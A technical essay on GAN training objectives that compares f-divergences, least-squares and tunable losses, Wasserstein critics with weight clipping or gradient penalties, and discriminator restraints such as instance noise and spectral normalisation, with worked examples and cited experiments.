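Nowozin and colleagues first fitted a single Gaussian to a mixture of Gaussians, which no single Gaussian can match exactly. The mean that minimized the divergence was 0.57 for Pearson, 1.01 for KL, 1.31 for the JSD and 1.58 for the reverse KL. Adversarial training came within 0.05 of each. When they measured every trained model under every divergence, each divergence was lowest for the model trained on it. The choice of f therefore matters when the generator cannot match the data.

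The image results were much less clear. On handwritten digits, Nowozin and colleagues estimated the log-likelihood of test images by placing a small Gaussian around each of about 16,000 generated images. Higher scores are better, and Pearson scored 429, KL 416, the JSD 367, the reverse KL 319 and the original GAN objective 305. They warned that this estimate is unreliable for images and that repeated runs differed by up to 50. The JSD and GAN objectives also differ only by constants, so they produce identical gradients. Their scores still differ by 62, so a gap of that size between two other divergences could be noise.

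Nowozin et al. (2016) trained a DCGAN-style model on 168,103 classroom photographs with the GAN, KL and squared Hellinger objectives, and judged the samples from all three equally realistic.

### Every f-divergence has a plateau

Suppose that the real and generated data do not overlap. Where only generated data lie, p/q is 0, so the integrand is q f(0), which adds up to f(0). Where only real data lie, q is zero and p/q is infinite. Rewriting q f(p/q) as p × f(u)/u, with u = p/q, shows that this region contributes the limit of f(t)/t as t grows. Therefore

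D_f(p‖q) = f(0) + limit of f(t)/t as t → ∞

The formula contains no positions or distances. Its value is the largest the divergence can take, a result that *f-divergence Inequalities* credits to Vajda. *Csiszár indices and interpolating copulas* (2026) derives the formula directly from the definition and shows that, when this maximum is positive and finite, only distributions without overlap reach it.

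For twice the JSD, both terms are log 2. The squared Hellinger distance in f-GAN's form, with f(u) = (√u − 1)², gives 1 + 1 = 2. KL gives 0 + ∞, reverse KL gives ∞ + 0, and Pearson χ² gives 1 + ∞. In the parallel-lines example, each of these values is the same for every nonzero θ, so neither the finite nor the infinite divergences provide a slope with respect to θ.

Even when the real and generated supports partly overlap, f-divergences don't depend on the distance between points. *Hockey stick f-divergences* (2026) gives the general formula as a sum of three terms: the contribution from the overlap, f(0) times the generated probability outside the real support, and the limit of f(t)/t as t → ∞ times the real probability outside the generated support. In the earlier three-point example, with probabilities (½, ½, 0) and (0, ½, ½), the shared point contributes nothing because its ratio is 1.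 Every f-divergence is then half its maximum, wherever the three points lie.

Unbounded divergences such as KL may even be harder to use than the JSD. *Graph-Informed Adversarial Modeling* (2026) uses the JSD instead of KL for experiments on discrete data because the JSD stays finite when the supports only partly match, which tends to make training more stable.

Shannon agrees that with a low-dimensional generator essentially all f-divergences are either undefined or have a gradient of exactly zero, but attributes the problem to the generator. Sensor noise alone makes almost any image possible as a photograph, so the density of real images is plausibly positive everywhere. A powerful discriminator can still label a very thin region around the generator's samples as fake without learning anything about real images.

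Limiting the discriminator's slope removes the plateau without changing f. *Lipschitz-Constrained Discriminators in Generative Modeling* (Pinto and Birmpa, 2026) studies the KL bound when the discriminator's output can change by at most L per unit of distance. This bound never exceeds the KL divergence or L times the Wasserstein-1 distance, and it approaches the KL divergence as L grows. For one real and one generated point a distance s apart, direct calculation gives a bound of exactly L × s, so the generator's gradient has size L however far away the data are. With the same limit on a JSD discriminator, the minimax gradient in the previous section's closing example was 0.0067 at s = 10. Pinto and Birmpa suggest starting with a small L and raising it as the distributions come closer, but they leave open whether this would make training more efficient.

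### How f weights each sample

When the distributions do overlap, f matters through the loss slope. To compare divergences, let every discriminator estimate the same quantity, the logit a = log(p/q), and write r = e^a for its estimate of the density ratio. Then T = f′(r), and a property of the conjugate gives f*(T) = r f′(r) − f(r). Differentiating with respect to a yields

weight of a sample = r² f″(r)

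which is the size of the generator's loss slope. For twice the JSD this is r/(1 + r), or D, the familiar minimax slope.

The two bell curves with means 0 and 4 show what the weights do. At the centre of the generated data, r is e^(−8).

| Divergence | Weight | Weight at the centre | Average weight over generated samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL(real‖generated) | r | 0.000335 | 1 |
| KL(generated‖real) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
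| Pearson chi-squared | 2r² | 2.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.8 × 10⁷ |
| Twice the JSD | r/(1 + r) | 0.000335 | 0.034 |

The logit's slope is −4 everywhere, so multiplying a weight by 4 gives the gradient with respect to θ. Both KL divergences equal 8 here and have a gradient of 4. With the reverse KL, every sample supplies that gradient. With KL(real‖generated), half of it comes from generated samples below zero, which occur about once in 31,600 draws. An ordinary batch would contain none of them and give almost no gradient, even though the divergence has no upper limit. This problem is even more extreme with the Pearson divergence.

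Shannon and colleagues argue that bounded divergences such as the JSD are likely to give weak gradients when the distributions are far apart, and that this concern does not apply to KL or reverse KL. This is correct for the exact gradient, but for a finite batch, only reverse KL avoids weak gradients in this example.

The reverse KL has a drawback for training the discriminator. The slope of the discriminator's objective on a real sample with logit a is e^(−a), which is about 22,000 when a = −10. Shannon therefore suggests training the discriminator with the ordinary cross-entropy and giving the generator the reverse KL weight of 1. This works in principle because the optimal logit is the same for every f.

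As with the two standard losses, none of these weights can help where the logit is flat.

### The divergence behind the non-saturating loss

Nowozin and colleagues extended the non-saturating trick to every f-divergence by having the generator maximise the average of T on its own samples instead of minimising −f*(T). They said this preserves the stationary point and found it useful. But it changes the weight from r² f″(r) to r f″(r), and so changes the divergence. In the KL row, the weight becomes 1, so a generator labelled "KL" that uses this update follows the gradient of the reverse KL.

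For the original GAN, the changed weight is 1/(1 + r), or 1 − D. Which divergence this corresponds to has been a point of disagreement. Arjovsky and Bottou proved that, with an optimal discriminator, the gradient of −log D equals that of

KL(q‖p) − 2 JSD(p, q)

They noted that the minus sign pushes the distributions apart, "which seems like a fault in the update". Their expression looks different from the divergence that Shannon and colleagues found, KL(½p + ½q‖p), but the two agree up to a factor of 2. Let m = ½p + ½q. Then

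2 KL(m‖p) = ∫ p log(m/p) + ∫ q log(m/p)

The left-hand integral is −KL(p‖m). In the other, log(m/p) = log(q/p) − log(q/m), so that integral is KL(q‖p) − KL(q‖m). Adding them gives

2 KL(m‖p) = KL(q‖p) − KL(p‖m) − KL(q‖m) = KL(q‖p) − 2 JSD(p, q)

Arjovsky and Bottou's expression is therefore exactly twice a KL divergence. It cannot be negative and is zero only when p = q, so the minus sign is not a flaw. For the bell curves four units apart, the reverse KL contributes a gradient of 4 and the JSD term subtracts 0.137, leaving 3.863, the average non-saturating gradient.

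Shannon and colleagues tested the result by fitting a single-Gaussian generator to data from a mixture of two Gaussians. Minimax training settled near the minimum of the JSD, while non-saturating training settled near the minimum of KL(m‖p), which has a different mean and width. The 2014 claim that both losses share a fixed point is guaranteed to hold only if the generator can match the data exactly.

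The result also weakens one argument against seeing GAN training as divergence minimisation. Fedus and colleagues pointed to separated Gaussians for which the non-saturating gradient is large and the JSD's gradient is tiny, but the JSD is the wrong divergence for that comparison. Their experiments with data on lines are harder to reconcile with that view, because KL(m‖p) is infinite there and has no gradient.

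### Why the generator may miss modes

Like the reverse KL, KL(m‖p) penalizes a generator lightly for leaving out data and heavily for producing obvious fakes. In the earlier example of cats and dogs, KL(m‖p) is just 0.131 for a generator that produces only cats, but infinite for one that turns 1% of its images into blurs.

The weights show the same preference. If dogs make up half of the real images but only 1% of the generated ones, r is 50 for a generated dog. The non-saturating loss gives that dog a weight of 1/51, so the few generated dogs barely influence the update. KL would give it a weight of 50.

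Arjovsky and Bottou used this asymmetry to explain why some GANs make good-looking but repetitive samples. It plausibly contributes when the generator cannot represent all the data. It doesn't explain why a generator that could represent every mode would drop some, since KL(m‖p) is still lowest when nothing is missing. Not every non-saturating GAN shows the pattern, either. Shannon and colleagues plotted the discriminator's outputs for StyleGAN, a high-quality face generator trained with this loss and a gradient penalty, and saw no substantial sign of missing modes.

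### Least-squares GANs

*Least Squares Generative Adversarial Networks* (Mao, Li and colleagues, 2016) introduced the squared-error losses that Franceschi and colleagues used in their two-point example. The motivation was that the non-saturating loss flattens out on the "real" side of the discriminator's boundary, so it barely moves generated samples there, even if they are far from the data. A squared error is flat only where the discriminator's output equals its target.

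With the targets from that example (1 for real data, −1 for generated data and 0 for the generator), the optimal score S is (p − q)/(p + q) and the generator minimises ½S². To find the corresponding divergence, Mao and colleagues added the average of ½S² over real data to the generator's loss and obtained, apart from a factor of one half,

∫ (p − q)² / (p + q) dx

This is the Pearson chi-squared divergence between p + q and 2q. When the supports are disjoint, the integrand is p where only real data lie and q where only generated data lie, so the integral is always 2. By the reasoning usually applied to the JSD, a least-squares generator should therefore receive no gradient either.

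As the two-point example showed, the generator receives a gradient wherever the discriminator's score has a nonzero slope, so its update is not the gradient of the divergence. The added real-data term is constant while the discriminator is fixed, but the optimal score changes with q, and the divergence includes the effect of that change.

The mismatch remains when the distributions overlap. A score of ½ means that real data are more probable than generated data at that point. Moving a generated sample from there to a higher score would reduce the divergence, but the generator's loss pushes the score down to 0. The chi-squared result therefore doesn't explain how this generator learns.

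The published images also came from a different version, which used targets of 0 for generated data and 1 for real data and trained the generator toward a discriminator output of 1. These targets do not satisfy the conditions of the chi-squared proof, although Mao and colleagues saw similar performance from both versions.

"Least Squares Generative Adversarial Networks" reports stability tests on networks trained on bedroom photographs, with batch normalisation, a layer that rescales activations and usually steadies training, removed. With the Adam optimiser and normalisation removed only from the generator, the least-squares GAN produced relatively good images in 5 of 10 runs, and the regular GAN never did. The least-squares GAN also did better with the RMSProp optimiser and no normalisation in either network. The two methods performed similarly in the other two combinations of optimiser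 and normalisation. These results are evidence that the least-squares loss can make training more robust, but the images were judged by eye, and the tests do not establish that vanishing gradients caused the regular GAN's worse results.

### Tunable losses

Later work turned the choice of loss into a setting. The α-loss replaces −log D with

α/(α − 1) × (1 − D^((α−1)/α))

which approaches −log D as α approaches 1. Using it for both networks gives a squared Hellinger objective at α = ½ and total variation, another f-divergence, as α goes to infinity. Welfert, Otstot and colleagues (2023), in *(αD, αG)-GANs*, gave the discriminator and generator separate values, αD and αG, and proved that with an optimal discriminator the generator minimises an f-divergence for a range of these values.

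The optimal discriminator's logit is αD × log(p/q), so setting αD below 1 makes the discriminator less confident. In the example with m = 4, setting αD = 0.2 changes the logit at the centre of the generated data from −8 to −1.6. The logit's slope also shrinks in magnitude, from −4 to −0.8, but the minimax gradient rises from 0.00134 to 0.134. This remedy only works if the real and generated distributions overlap. If their supports are disjoint, the logit is infinite and scaling it leaves it infinite, so the optimal discriminator is perfect for every αD.

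Welfert and colleagues trained GANs on eight narrow Gaussians arranged in a ring, with 200 random starts per setting. The ordinary minimax GAN found all eight clusters in 46% of runs and none in 30%. With αD = 0.3 and αG = 1, the GAN found all eight in 87% of runs and none in 2%. For images made by stacking three handwritten digits, they compared non-saturating versions instead. GANs with tuned values of α kept more of the 1,000 digit combinations than the standard and least-squares GANs across different learning rates and training lengths.

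## The Wasserstein objective and what its critic measures

The Wasserstein-1 distance is the minimum average distance that probability mass must move to turn one distribution into another, so unlike the f-divergences, it depends on how far apart the distributions are. The Wasserstein GAN (WGAN) replaces the discriminator with a critic trained to estimate this distance.

### The cost of moving probability

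A transport plan specifies how much probability moves from each generated point to each real point. Each plan has a total, which is the sum over all moves of the amount moved times the distance. The Wasserstein-1 distance, W₁, is the smallest total over all plans.

In the earlier three-point example, the real probabilities were (½, ½, 0) and the generated ones (0, ½, ½). With the points at 0, 1 and 2, an optimal transport plan moves half of the probability from 2 to 0, so W₁ = ½ × 2 = 1. If the third point is at 1,000 instead, W₁ is 500, and if it is at 0.001, W₁ is 0.0005. The JSD is 0.347 in all three cases.

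For the parallel lines, the transport plan with the smallest average distance slides every generated point (θ, z) sideways to (0, z). Every point has to travel at least |θ| under any plan, so W₁ = |θ|. The slope is 1 for positive θ and −1 for negative θ, so gradient descent always steps in the direction of the data. With a step size of 0.1, θ goes from 1 to 0 in ten steps. But the size of the slope doesn't depend on the remaining distance, so at θ = 0.001 the slope is still 1 and the same step overshoots to −0.099.

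Arjovsky and colleagues proved that for ordinary feedforward generators with Gaussian or uniform noise, W₁ is continuous in the generator's parameters and differentiable almost everywhere, neither of which is guaranteed for the JSD.

### From transport plans to a critic

Finding the cheapest plan between two distributions of images is intractable, so WGANs use an equivalent formula. A function f is K-Lipschitz if its values at any two points differ by at most K times the distance between them. The formula is

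W₁ = the largest value, over all 1-Lipschitz f, of (average of f over real samples) − (average of f over generated samples)

If a plan moves probability from y to x, then f(x) − f(y) is at most the distance between x and y. Averaging over the plan shows that no critic can score higher than the average distance the plan moves probability. The best critic's score equals the smallest such average over all plans, by a theorem called Kantorovich-Rubinstein duality.

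For the parallel lines with θ > 0, the best critic is minus the horizontal coordinate. It gives 0 on the line of real data and −θ on the line of generated data, a difference of θ. Zhao uses the same critic for two separated points.

Without the limit on slope, multiplying f by 10 would multiply the score by 10, so the score would have no maximum. With a limit of K instead of 1, the maximum is K × W₁. Limiting the critic's output instead of its slope brings the plateau back. If f can take any values between −1 and 1, the best score for the parallel lines is 2 at every nonzero θ. Arjovsky and colleagues note that this alternative amounts to the total variation distance, which behaves much like the JSD.

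The slope limit also fixes a weakness of the original discriminator. For bell curves with means 0 and 10, a discriminator whose logit was flat around the generated data came within 0.00001 of the best possible objective. For the same curves, a 1-Lipschitz critic that falls at full slope between 4 and 6 and is flat elsewhere scores about 2, while the best critic, f(x) = −x, scores 10. Because the critic can change by at most one unit per unit of distance, any flat region between the two distributions lowers its score.

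The generator's loss is −f(g(z)). It has no sigmoid to flatten it, so its slope with respect to the critic's score is −1 for every sample. For two bell curves m apart, the generator's gradient is therefore exactly 1 whether m is 4, 10 or 1,000. With the minimax loss, the average gradient at m = 10 was 4.5 × 10⁻⁶.

This is why Arjovsky and colleagues recommend training the critic to its optimum. As with the minimax loss, the gradient computed with an optimal critic held fixed equals the gradient of the underlying distance, but the Wasserstein gradient doesn't vanish when the supports separate. *On discretisation drift and smoothness regularisation in neural network training* (2023) makes the related point that the optimal Wasserstein critic is well defined on disjoint supports and doesn't have to be approximated to be useful.

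The optimal transport plan pairs generated points with real points. Gulrajani, Ahmed and colleagues (2017) proved in *Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs* that, along the straight line between two paired points, the optimal critic's gradient has length 1 and points towards the real point. The proof assumes that the critic is differentiable along that line and that the plan moves all of the probability.

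An optimal critic may not be differentiable everywhere on finite samples. *Kantorovich Strikes Back! Wasserstein GANs are not Optimal Transport?* (Korotin, Kolesov and Burnaev, 2022) illustrates this with a generated point at 0 and a real point at 1. The critic f(x) = x is optimal, but so is one that equals x for positive x and 0 otherwise, which has a kink at the generated point. Both rise with slope 1 from the generated point to the real one. The slope limit determines an optimal critic's slope between the points but not beyond them.

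### The algorithm and its weight clipping

Arjovsky and colleagues turned the formula into a training procedure with few changes to an ordinary GAN:

1. Draw 64 real images and 64 noise vectors. Change the critic's weights to increase its average score on real images minus its average score on generated ones.
2. Clip every critic weight to the range from −0.01 to 0.01. Do both steps five times.
3. Draw 64 fresh noise vectors and change the generator's weights to increase the critic's average score on its samples.

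Clipping limits the critic's slope because a network with bounded weights can only change its output by a bounded amount for a given change in input. The resulting limit K depends on the architecture and its value is unknown, so the critic estimates K × W₁ at best. K only rescales the generator's gradient. RMSProp, the optimiser in these experiments, largely cancels this rescaling because it divides each update by the recent size of the gradients. Arjovsky and colleagues chose RMSProp after training sometimes became unstable with Adam, which uses momentum.

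"Wasserstein GAN" calls weight clipping "a clearly terrible way to enforce a Lipschitz constraint". If the clipping range is wide, the weights can take a long time to reach its limits, which makes it harder to train the critic to its optimum. If the range is narrow, gradients can vanish in a critic with many layers or without batch normalisation. The paper still uses clipping because it is simple and already worked well, and invites other researchers to improve on it.

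Gulrajani and colleagues demonstrated both problems. They trained clipped critics to their optimum on simple two-dimensional datasets, with the generated distribution fixed at the real data plus Gaussian noise. The critics learned very simple surfaces that missed the finer structure of the data, and most of their weights moved to either end of the clipping range. This makes sense because a steeper critic scores higher, and under clipping the steepest functions have extreme weights, which leaves few weights to represent the data's shape.

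For the other test, Gulrajani and colleagues used a 12-layer critic with clipping limits of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001. At each limit, the gradient either grew or shrank exponentially as it passed back through the layers. If each layer halves the gradient, 12 layers reduce it to 0.00024 of its original size, and if each layer doubles it, they multiply it by 4,096. The generator's gradient has to pass through all of these layers, so a WGAN can have a vanishing gradient even though its loss slope is always −1. They do not claim that these problems always occur, and they note that batch normalisation in the critic reduces them, although very deep critics often still failed to converge.

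### The gradient penalty

Their alternative leaves the weights free and penalises the critic directly when its slope differs from 1. The critic minimises

average of f over generated samples − average of f over real samples + λ × average of (‖∇f(x̂)‖ − 1)²

where ‖∇f(x̂)‖ is the length of the critic's gradient with respect to its input, and λ = 10 in all their experiments. Each point x̂ lies between a real image x and a generated image g(z):

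x̂ = εx + (1 − ε)g(z), with ε drawn uniformly between 0 and 1

The critic's slope can't be checked everywhere. In theory, it should be 1 along the lines between optimally paired real and generated images, but those pairs are unknown, so the algorithm checks the slope along lines between random pairs. Gulrajani and colleagues also removed batch normalisation from the critic, because it makes the score of one image depend on the rest of the batch, while the penalty treats each image separately.

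The penalty discourages slopes both above and below 1. A one-sided version, which penalises only slopes above 1, is closer to the Lipschitz constraint, but Gulrajani and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the two.

A penalty, unlike a constraint, lets the critic exceed a slope of 1 when the gain in score outweighs the penalty. Suppose one real and one generated point are a distance s apart and the critic has slope v between them. It maximises sv − λ(v − 1)², which gives v = 1 + s/(2λ) and a maximum of s + s²/(4λ). For s = 10 and λ = 10, the slope is 1.5 and the maximum is 12.5, although W₁ is 10. Raising λ to 100 lowers the maximum to 10.25.

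*Wasserstein GANs with Gradient Penalty Compute Congested Transport* (Milne and Nachman, 2021) proves that, for the one-sided penalty and distributions with bounded densities, the critic's best objective is larger than W₁ unless the distributions match. It equals the cost of congested transport, in which moving probability through a region costs more when a lot of other probability passes through it. Where probability flows, the critic's slope exceeds 1 by the amount of traffic divided by the product of λ and the density of the penalty points x̂. The critic's gradient therefore depends on how much probability has to move as well as the direction.

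### How far the estimates are from the distance

Recent descriptions still credit the WGAN's success to the Wasserstein distance itself. Tekalp writes that the critic's continuous score ensures the generator always has a gradient to follow. *How well do generative models solve inverse problems?* (2026), a benchmark that includes a WGAN, says that replacing the JSD with W₁ addresses key shortcomings of conventional GANs. If this is why WGANs work, trained critics should estimate W₁ reasonably well, and better estimates should help the generator.

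Mallasto, Montúfar and Gerolin (2019), in *How Well Do WGANs Estimate the Wasserstein Metric?*, tested both predictions. They compared clipping and the gradient penalty with a method called the c-transform, which lets f be any function but replaces its value at each generated point y by

the largest value, over real points x in the batch, of f(x) − (distance from x to y)

This builds the constraint into the score, which can then never exceed the true distance between the two batches. In one experiment, they trained critics for 500 steps on two sets of 512 images and computed the true distance with a standard optimal transport solver:

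| Dataset | True distance | c-transform | Gradient penalty | Weight clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 12.65 | 12.64 | 4.21 | 2.03 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 24.78 | 24.77 | 11.10 | 4.00 |
| CelebA (faces) | 43.07 | 43.06 | 28.17 | 20.93 |

When Mallasto and colleagues trained the gradient-penalty critics on batches of 64 instead, the estimates fell further, to 1.49, 3.59 and 10.10.

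The comparison is somewhat unfair to clipping, since its inventors claimed only to estimate the distance up to the unknown factor K. The comparison also uses short training runs. In a longer run on CIFAR-10, the clipped and penalised critics had still not fully converged after 15,000 steps. This probably explains why the penalised critics' estimates were too low, when an optimal penalised critic's estimate should be too high.

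In *Wasserstein GANs Work Because They Fail (to Approximate the Wasserstein Distance)*, Stanczuk, Etmann and colleagues (2021) trained a gradient-penalty critic for 300,000 steps, whereas the critic in an actual WGAN typically gets ten or fewer before the generator changes. They trained it in batches of 64 on two fixed sets of 10,000 CIFAR-10 images with a true distance of 41.21. They divided the critic's score by its largest measured slope, to correct for slopes above 1, and the result was about ten times too small. Changing λ, the batch size, the learning rate or the architecture did not fix the error.

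The same happened in two dimensions, where sampling is not a problem. After a WGAN had learned a mixture of eight Gaussians, the true distance was 6.92 times the corrected estimate.

Dividing by the largest slope is necessary for a valid estimate of W₁, but it makes the result sensitive to a single steep spot. A critic could have a slope close to 1 around nearly every sample and still do badly on this test. The experiments show that the critic's score is not a reliable measure of W₁, but they provide less evidence about the gradients the generator receives.

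### Better estimates and blurrier faces

The other prediction failed more surprisingly. Mallasto and colleagues trained generators on faces for 50,000 steps with each method. The c-transform tracked the distance between batches much more closely than the gradient penalty did, but it produced blurry faces that looked like averages of several people. The gradient penalty produced the best images. Stanczuk and colleagues repeated the comparison at higher resolution with an architecture based on StyleGAN and got the same result.

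Stanczuk and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that the distance between two batches poorly approximates the distance between the full distributions. In d dimensions, the error shrinks only as n^(−1/d), where n is the number of samples. Here d is the number of ways in which the images vary, perhaps about 20 for these datasets, so they used d = 20. Halving the error then takes 2²⁰, or about a million, times as many samples. They drew pairs of samples from the same 20-dimensional Gaussian, for which the true distance is zero, and found that the estimate was still far from zero with 10,000 samples. By extrapolating, they estimated that an error of 0.1 would require more than 10²⁰ samples.

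Small batches add noise and can also make bad images look better than good ones. Stanczuk and colleagues measured the average distance from random batches of real faces to three other batches. The distance was 47.91 for a batch that repeated the average face and 39.44 for a batch of "cluster centres", each a blurry blend of similar faces. It was larger than either for a batch of actual photographs. This happens because two random points in a high-dimensional Gaussian are about √2 times as far from each other as from the mean. Unless the batches are large enough to contain close matches, repeating the mean gives a smaller distance than drawing real samples. Minimising the distance between small batches therefore pushes a generator towards blurry images.

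The other explanation is that W₁ measures the distance between two images by comparing their pixels. A 64 × 64 colour image has 12,288 values, each between 0 and 1. Brightening every value by 0.1 moves the image by 0.1 × √12,288, or about 11.1. Changing every value in a 6 × 6 patch by 0.5, enough to ruin an eye, moves it by only 0.5 × √108, or about 5.2. Stanczuk and colleagues show similar mismatches in ImageNet photographs, where a slightly altered image can be further from the original than a picture of something else.

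To separate the two explanations, they replaced W₁ with the Sinkhorn divergence, a smoothed version that needs far fewer samples when the smoothing is strong. They also removed the critic and computed the divergence exactly for each batch. The faces remained blurry at every level of smoothing. This supports the pixel explanation, but not conclusively, because no run estimated the true W₁ between the full distributions. With weak smoothing the batches are still too small, and with strong smoothing the divergence approaches the maximum mean discrepancy rather than W₁.

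That gap matters because W₁ is zero only when the two distributions are identical, whichever distance is used between images, so a generator that reduced the exact W₁ to zero would match the distribution of real faces perfectly. Pixel distance does harm when the generator can't reach that match, either because it cannot represent the data or because it sees only small batches. The blurry faces are therefore strong evidence against minimising the distance between batches, but weaker evidence against W₁ itself.

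### What the generator needs from the critic

Defenders of the Wasserstein account can reply that the generator uses only the gradient of the critic's score. Korotin and colleagues tested this gradient directly. They built pairs of distributions by starting from a known 1-Lipschitz function and moving probability along the lines where the function is steepest, so they could calculate W₁ and the optimal gradient exactly. The pairs included distributions in up to 128 dimensions and two sets of images.

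As in the earlier studies, none of the methods estimated W₁ reliably. But on the face images, the critic's gradients under the gradient penalty had a cosine similarity above 0.9 with the correct ones (1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular). Their lengths were less accurate than their directions. Weight clipping also gave a positive similarity, but a notably lower one.

Some methods estimated the distance well but gave poor gradients. *Training Wasserstein GANs without gradient penalties* (2021) enforces the slope limit through a variant of the c-transform. In Korotin and colleagues' test on faces, this method gave a meaningful estimate of W₁, but its gradient was almost unrelated to the correct one. Solving the transport problem exactly for each batch also gave gradients nearly unrelated to the correct ones in high dimensions. This may partly explain why the methods with the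 best estimates produced poor faces.

The test used fixed pairs of artificial distributions and trained the penalised critic for 20,000 steps on the image pairs. Korotin and colleagues acknowledge that this setup may not reflect a real WGAN, in which the generator keeps changing. Mallasto and colleagues provide some evidence from actual training with simple fully connected critics. The estimates from clipping and the gradient penalty fluctuated widely, but the true distance between real and generated batches fell consistently.

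The critic's score can also be useful without being accurate. If it were always a tenth of W₁, it would still halve whenever W₁ halved. When Arjovsky and colleagues trained two different generators on bedroom photographs, the score fell as the images improved. In a third run, which failed, neither the score nor the images changed. The JSD estimate did not track image quality in this way. The researchers cautioned that the score's unknown scale makes it hard to compare models with different critics.

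Gulrajani and colleagues found that the gradient penalty preserved this behaviour on bedroom images, but not when they trained a large critic on only 1,000 images of digits. The critic overfitted, its scores on training and held-out images diverged, and they concluded that the score no longer reliably tracked image quality. In Stanczuk and colleagues' StyleGAN-based experiment, the loss did not decrease even though the faces kept improving. The score is therefore useful in some setups, but a flat curve does not prove that the generator has stopped learning.

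Stanczuk and colleagues think that limiting the slope helps for reasons unrelated to W₁. They trained an ordinary non-saturating GAN and a WGAN on the eight-Gaussian mixture, each with a discriminator or critic built so that its slope could not exceed 1. Both did better than their usual versions, although the ordinary GAN's objective has no theoretical connection to W₁. This evidence is suggestive at most, because it is a visual comparison on a two-dimensional problem. It is also compatible with Korotin and colleagues' result. A slope limit can keep an ordinary discriminator from going flat between the distributions, and in a WGAN it can also point the gradient roughly along the optimal transport route to the data.

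## Image GANs: changing the objective or restraining the discriminator

Unlike an ordinary GAN, a Wasserstein GAN with a gradient penalty has no sigmoid in its loss, and the penalty controls how steeply the critic's score can change. Either difference could explain its success with images. To separate their effects, researchers have restrained ordinary discriminators while keeping the original losses, and compared the results with those of Wasserstein GANs.

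### Noise on the discriminator's inputs

The oldest of these restraints predates the Wasserstein GAN and comes from *Amortised MAP Inference for Image Super-resolution*, in which Sønderby, Caballero and colleagues (2016) trained a GAN to turn low-resolution images into plausible high-resolution ones. Their generator's loss was −a, where a is the discriminator's logit. The loss therefore had a slope of −1 with respect to a for every sample, and a saturated output could not weaken the gradient. They still described GANs as highly unstable in practice. They blamed the lack of overlap between the supports of the real and generated distributions, because many discriminators can then separate the data perfectly, while the convergence theory assumes a unique optimal one.

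Sønderby and colleagues' remedy, instance noise, adds random noise to both real and generated images before they reach the discriminator. Gaussian noise gives both distributions a positive density everywhere, so there is only one optimal discriminator. They argued that one can then safely train the discriminator to convergence at each step and gradually reduce the noise.

The parallel lines show how much noise this takes. Put the lines a distance of 1 apart and add Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ. The optimal logit then falls from the real line to the generated one with slope −1/σ², and direct calculation gives the following gradients at the centre of the generated line:

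| Noise σ | Logit slope | D | Minimax gradient | Non-saturating gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | 0.378 | 0.378 | 0.622 |
| 0.3 | −11.1 | 0.0039 | 0.043 | 11.1 |
| 0.1 | −100 | 1.9 × 10⁻²² | 1.9 × 10⁻²⁰ | 100 |

Adding any amount of noise to the real and generated samples gives the optimal discriminator's logit a slope in the right direction. But the discriminator's output stays saturated unless the noise is roughly as wide as the gap between the two distributions, so with only a little noise the minimax loss still gives almost no gradient. The non-saturating loss gives a very large gradient in that case.

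Arjovsky and Bottou also recommended adding noise to the discriminator's inputs. They showed that with an optimal discriminator for the noisy data, the gradient moves each generated sample towards nearby real points and away from nearby generated ones. They warned that the generator's update must use noisy samples too, because clean generated samples lie on a surface of zero volume. A discriminator trained on noisy data can be wrong everywhere on that surface without increasing its loss, and the generator would learn to exploit those errors.

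They then proved a bound that connects the noisy JSD to the Wasserstein-1 distance between the original distributions:

W₁(real, generated) ≤ 2√V + 2C × √JSD(noisy real, noisy generated)

Here V is the average squared length of the noise vector, and C is the diameter of a ball that contains all the noisy samples. Gaussian noise must be clipped for such a ball to exist. The proof goes from the real data to the noisy real data, then to the noisy generated data, and finally to the clean generated data. The first and last steps each move probability by at most √V on average, which accounts for the 2√V. In the middle step, at most a share 2√JSD of the probability has to move, and none of it has to move further than C.

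For 64 × 64 colour images with pixel values between 0 and 1, noise of standard deviation 0.1 per pixel makes √V about 11.1. C is at least 111, the distance between an all-black and an all-white image. If training lowers the noisy JSD to 0.01, the bound is about 22 + 22 = 44. No two distributions in the ball can be further apart than C, so the bound adds information only when the noisy JSD is below 0.25.

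Reducing the noise lowers V, but for a fixed generator it raises the noisy JSD, which returns to log 2 at zero noise if the supports don't overlap. The noise can therefore shrink only as fast as the generator approaches the data. The bound guarantees that a generator with a small noisy JSD and little noise is close to the data, but not that training will produce one.

### A penalty in place of noise

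Sampling noise for thousands of pixels makes training more variable, and averaging out that variability takes many samples. Roth, Nowozin and colleagues (2017), in *Stabilizing Training of Generative Adversarial Networks through Regularization*, therefore calculated approximately what the noise does on average. Small random displacements change the average value of a function in proportion to its curvature, so noise of variance γ adds curvature terms to the discriminator's objective. Near the optimal discriminator these terms cancel between the real and generated data, apart from a penalty on the logit's gradient. For the original GAN objective, the penalty is γ/2 times

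average over real data of (1 − D)² ‖∇a‖² + average over generated data of D² ‖∇a‖²

The weights (1 − D)² and D² are close to zero wherever the discriminator is confident and correct. For the two bell curves four units apart, D is 0.000335 at the centre of the generated data. The logit's slope there is −4, so its square would add 16 to an unweighted penalty but adds only 0.0000018 to this one. The penalty therefore does little to limit the logit's slope once the discriminator has saturated.

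This can defeat the purpose of the penalty. In the earlier example, the real data is at +1, the generated data is at −1 and the logit is wx. Roth and colleagues suggested either a constant γ of 0.1 or a γ that starts at 2 and shrinks during training. Direct calculation shows that with either value the discriminator still gains by increasing w without limit. Adding actual noise of variance 2 would have stopped it at w = 1. The approximation assumes that the noise is small and that the discriminator is close to its optimum for the noisy data, and neither is true here.

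Roth and colleagues nevertheless reported stable training and better-looking samples on several image datasets. They considered their method a less drastic change than the Wasserstein GAN, because it keeps the f-divergence and uses distances between images only at the scale of the noise.

### Limiting every layer

Spectral normalisation, which Takeru Miyato and colleagues introduced in 2018, limits the discriminator's slope by rescaling its weights. Each layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix, which stretches some directions more than others. The method divides each matrix by its largest stretch factor. For example, if a matrix stretches one direction by 3 and another by 0.5, the rescaled matrix stretches them by 1 and 0.17. ReLU units never increase distances, so in a plain network of such layers, the logit changes by at most 1 per unit of distance between inputs.

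This limit holds everywhere, including at points that training never samples, which a gradient penalty does not guarantee. It also constrains each weight matrix as a whole, whereas weight clipping constrains each entry separately. But the limit for the whole network is the product of the most that each layer can stretch its input, and the directions that one layer stretches most may not be those that the next layer stretches most. The actual slope can therefore be much smaller than 1.

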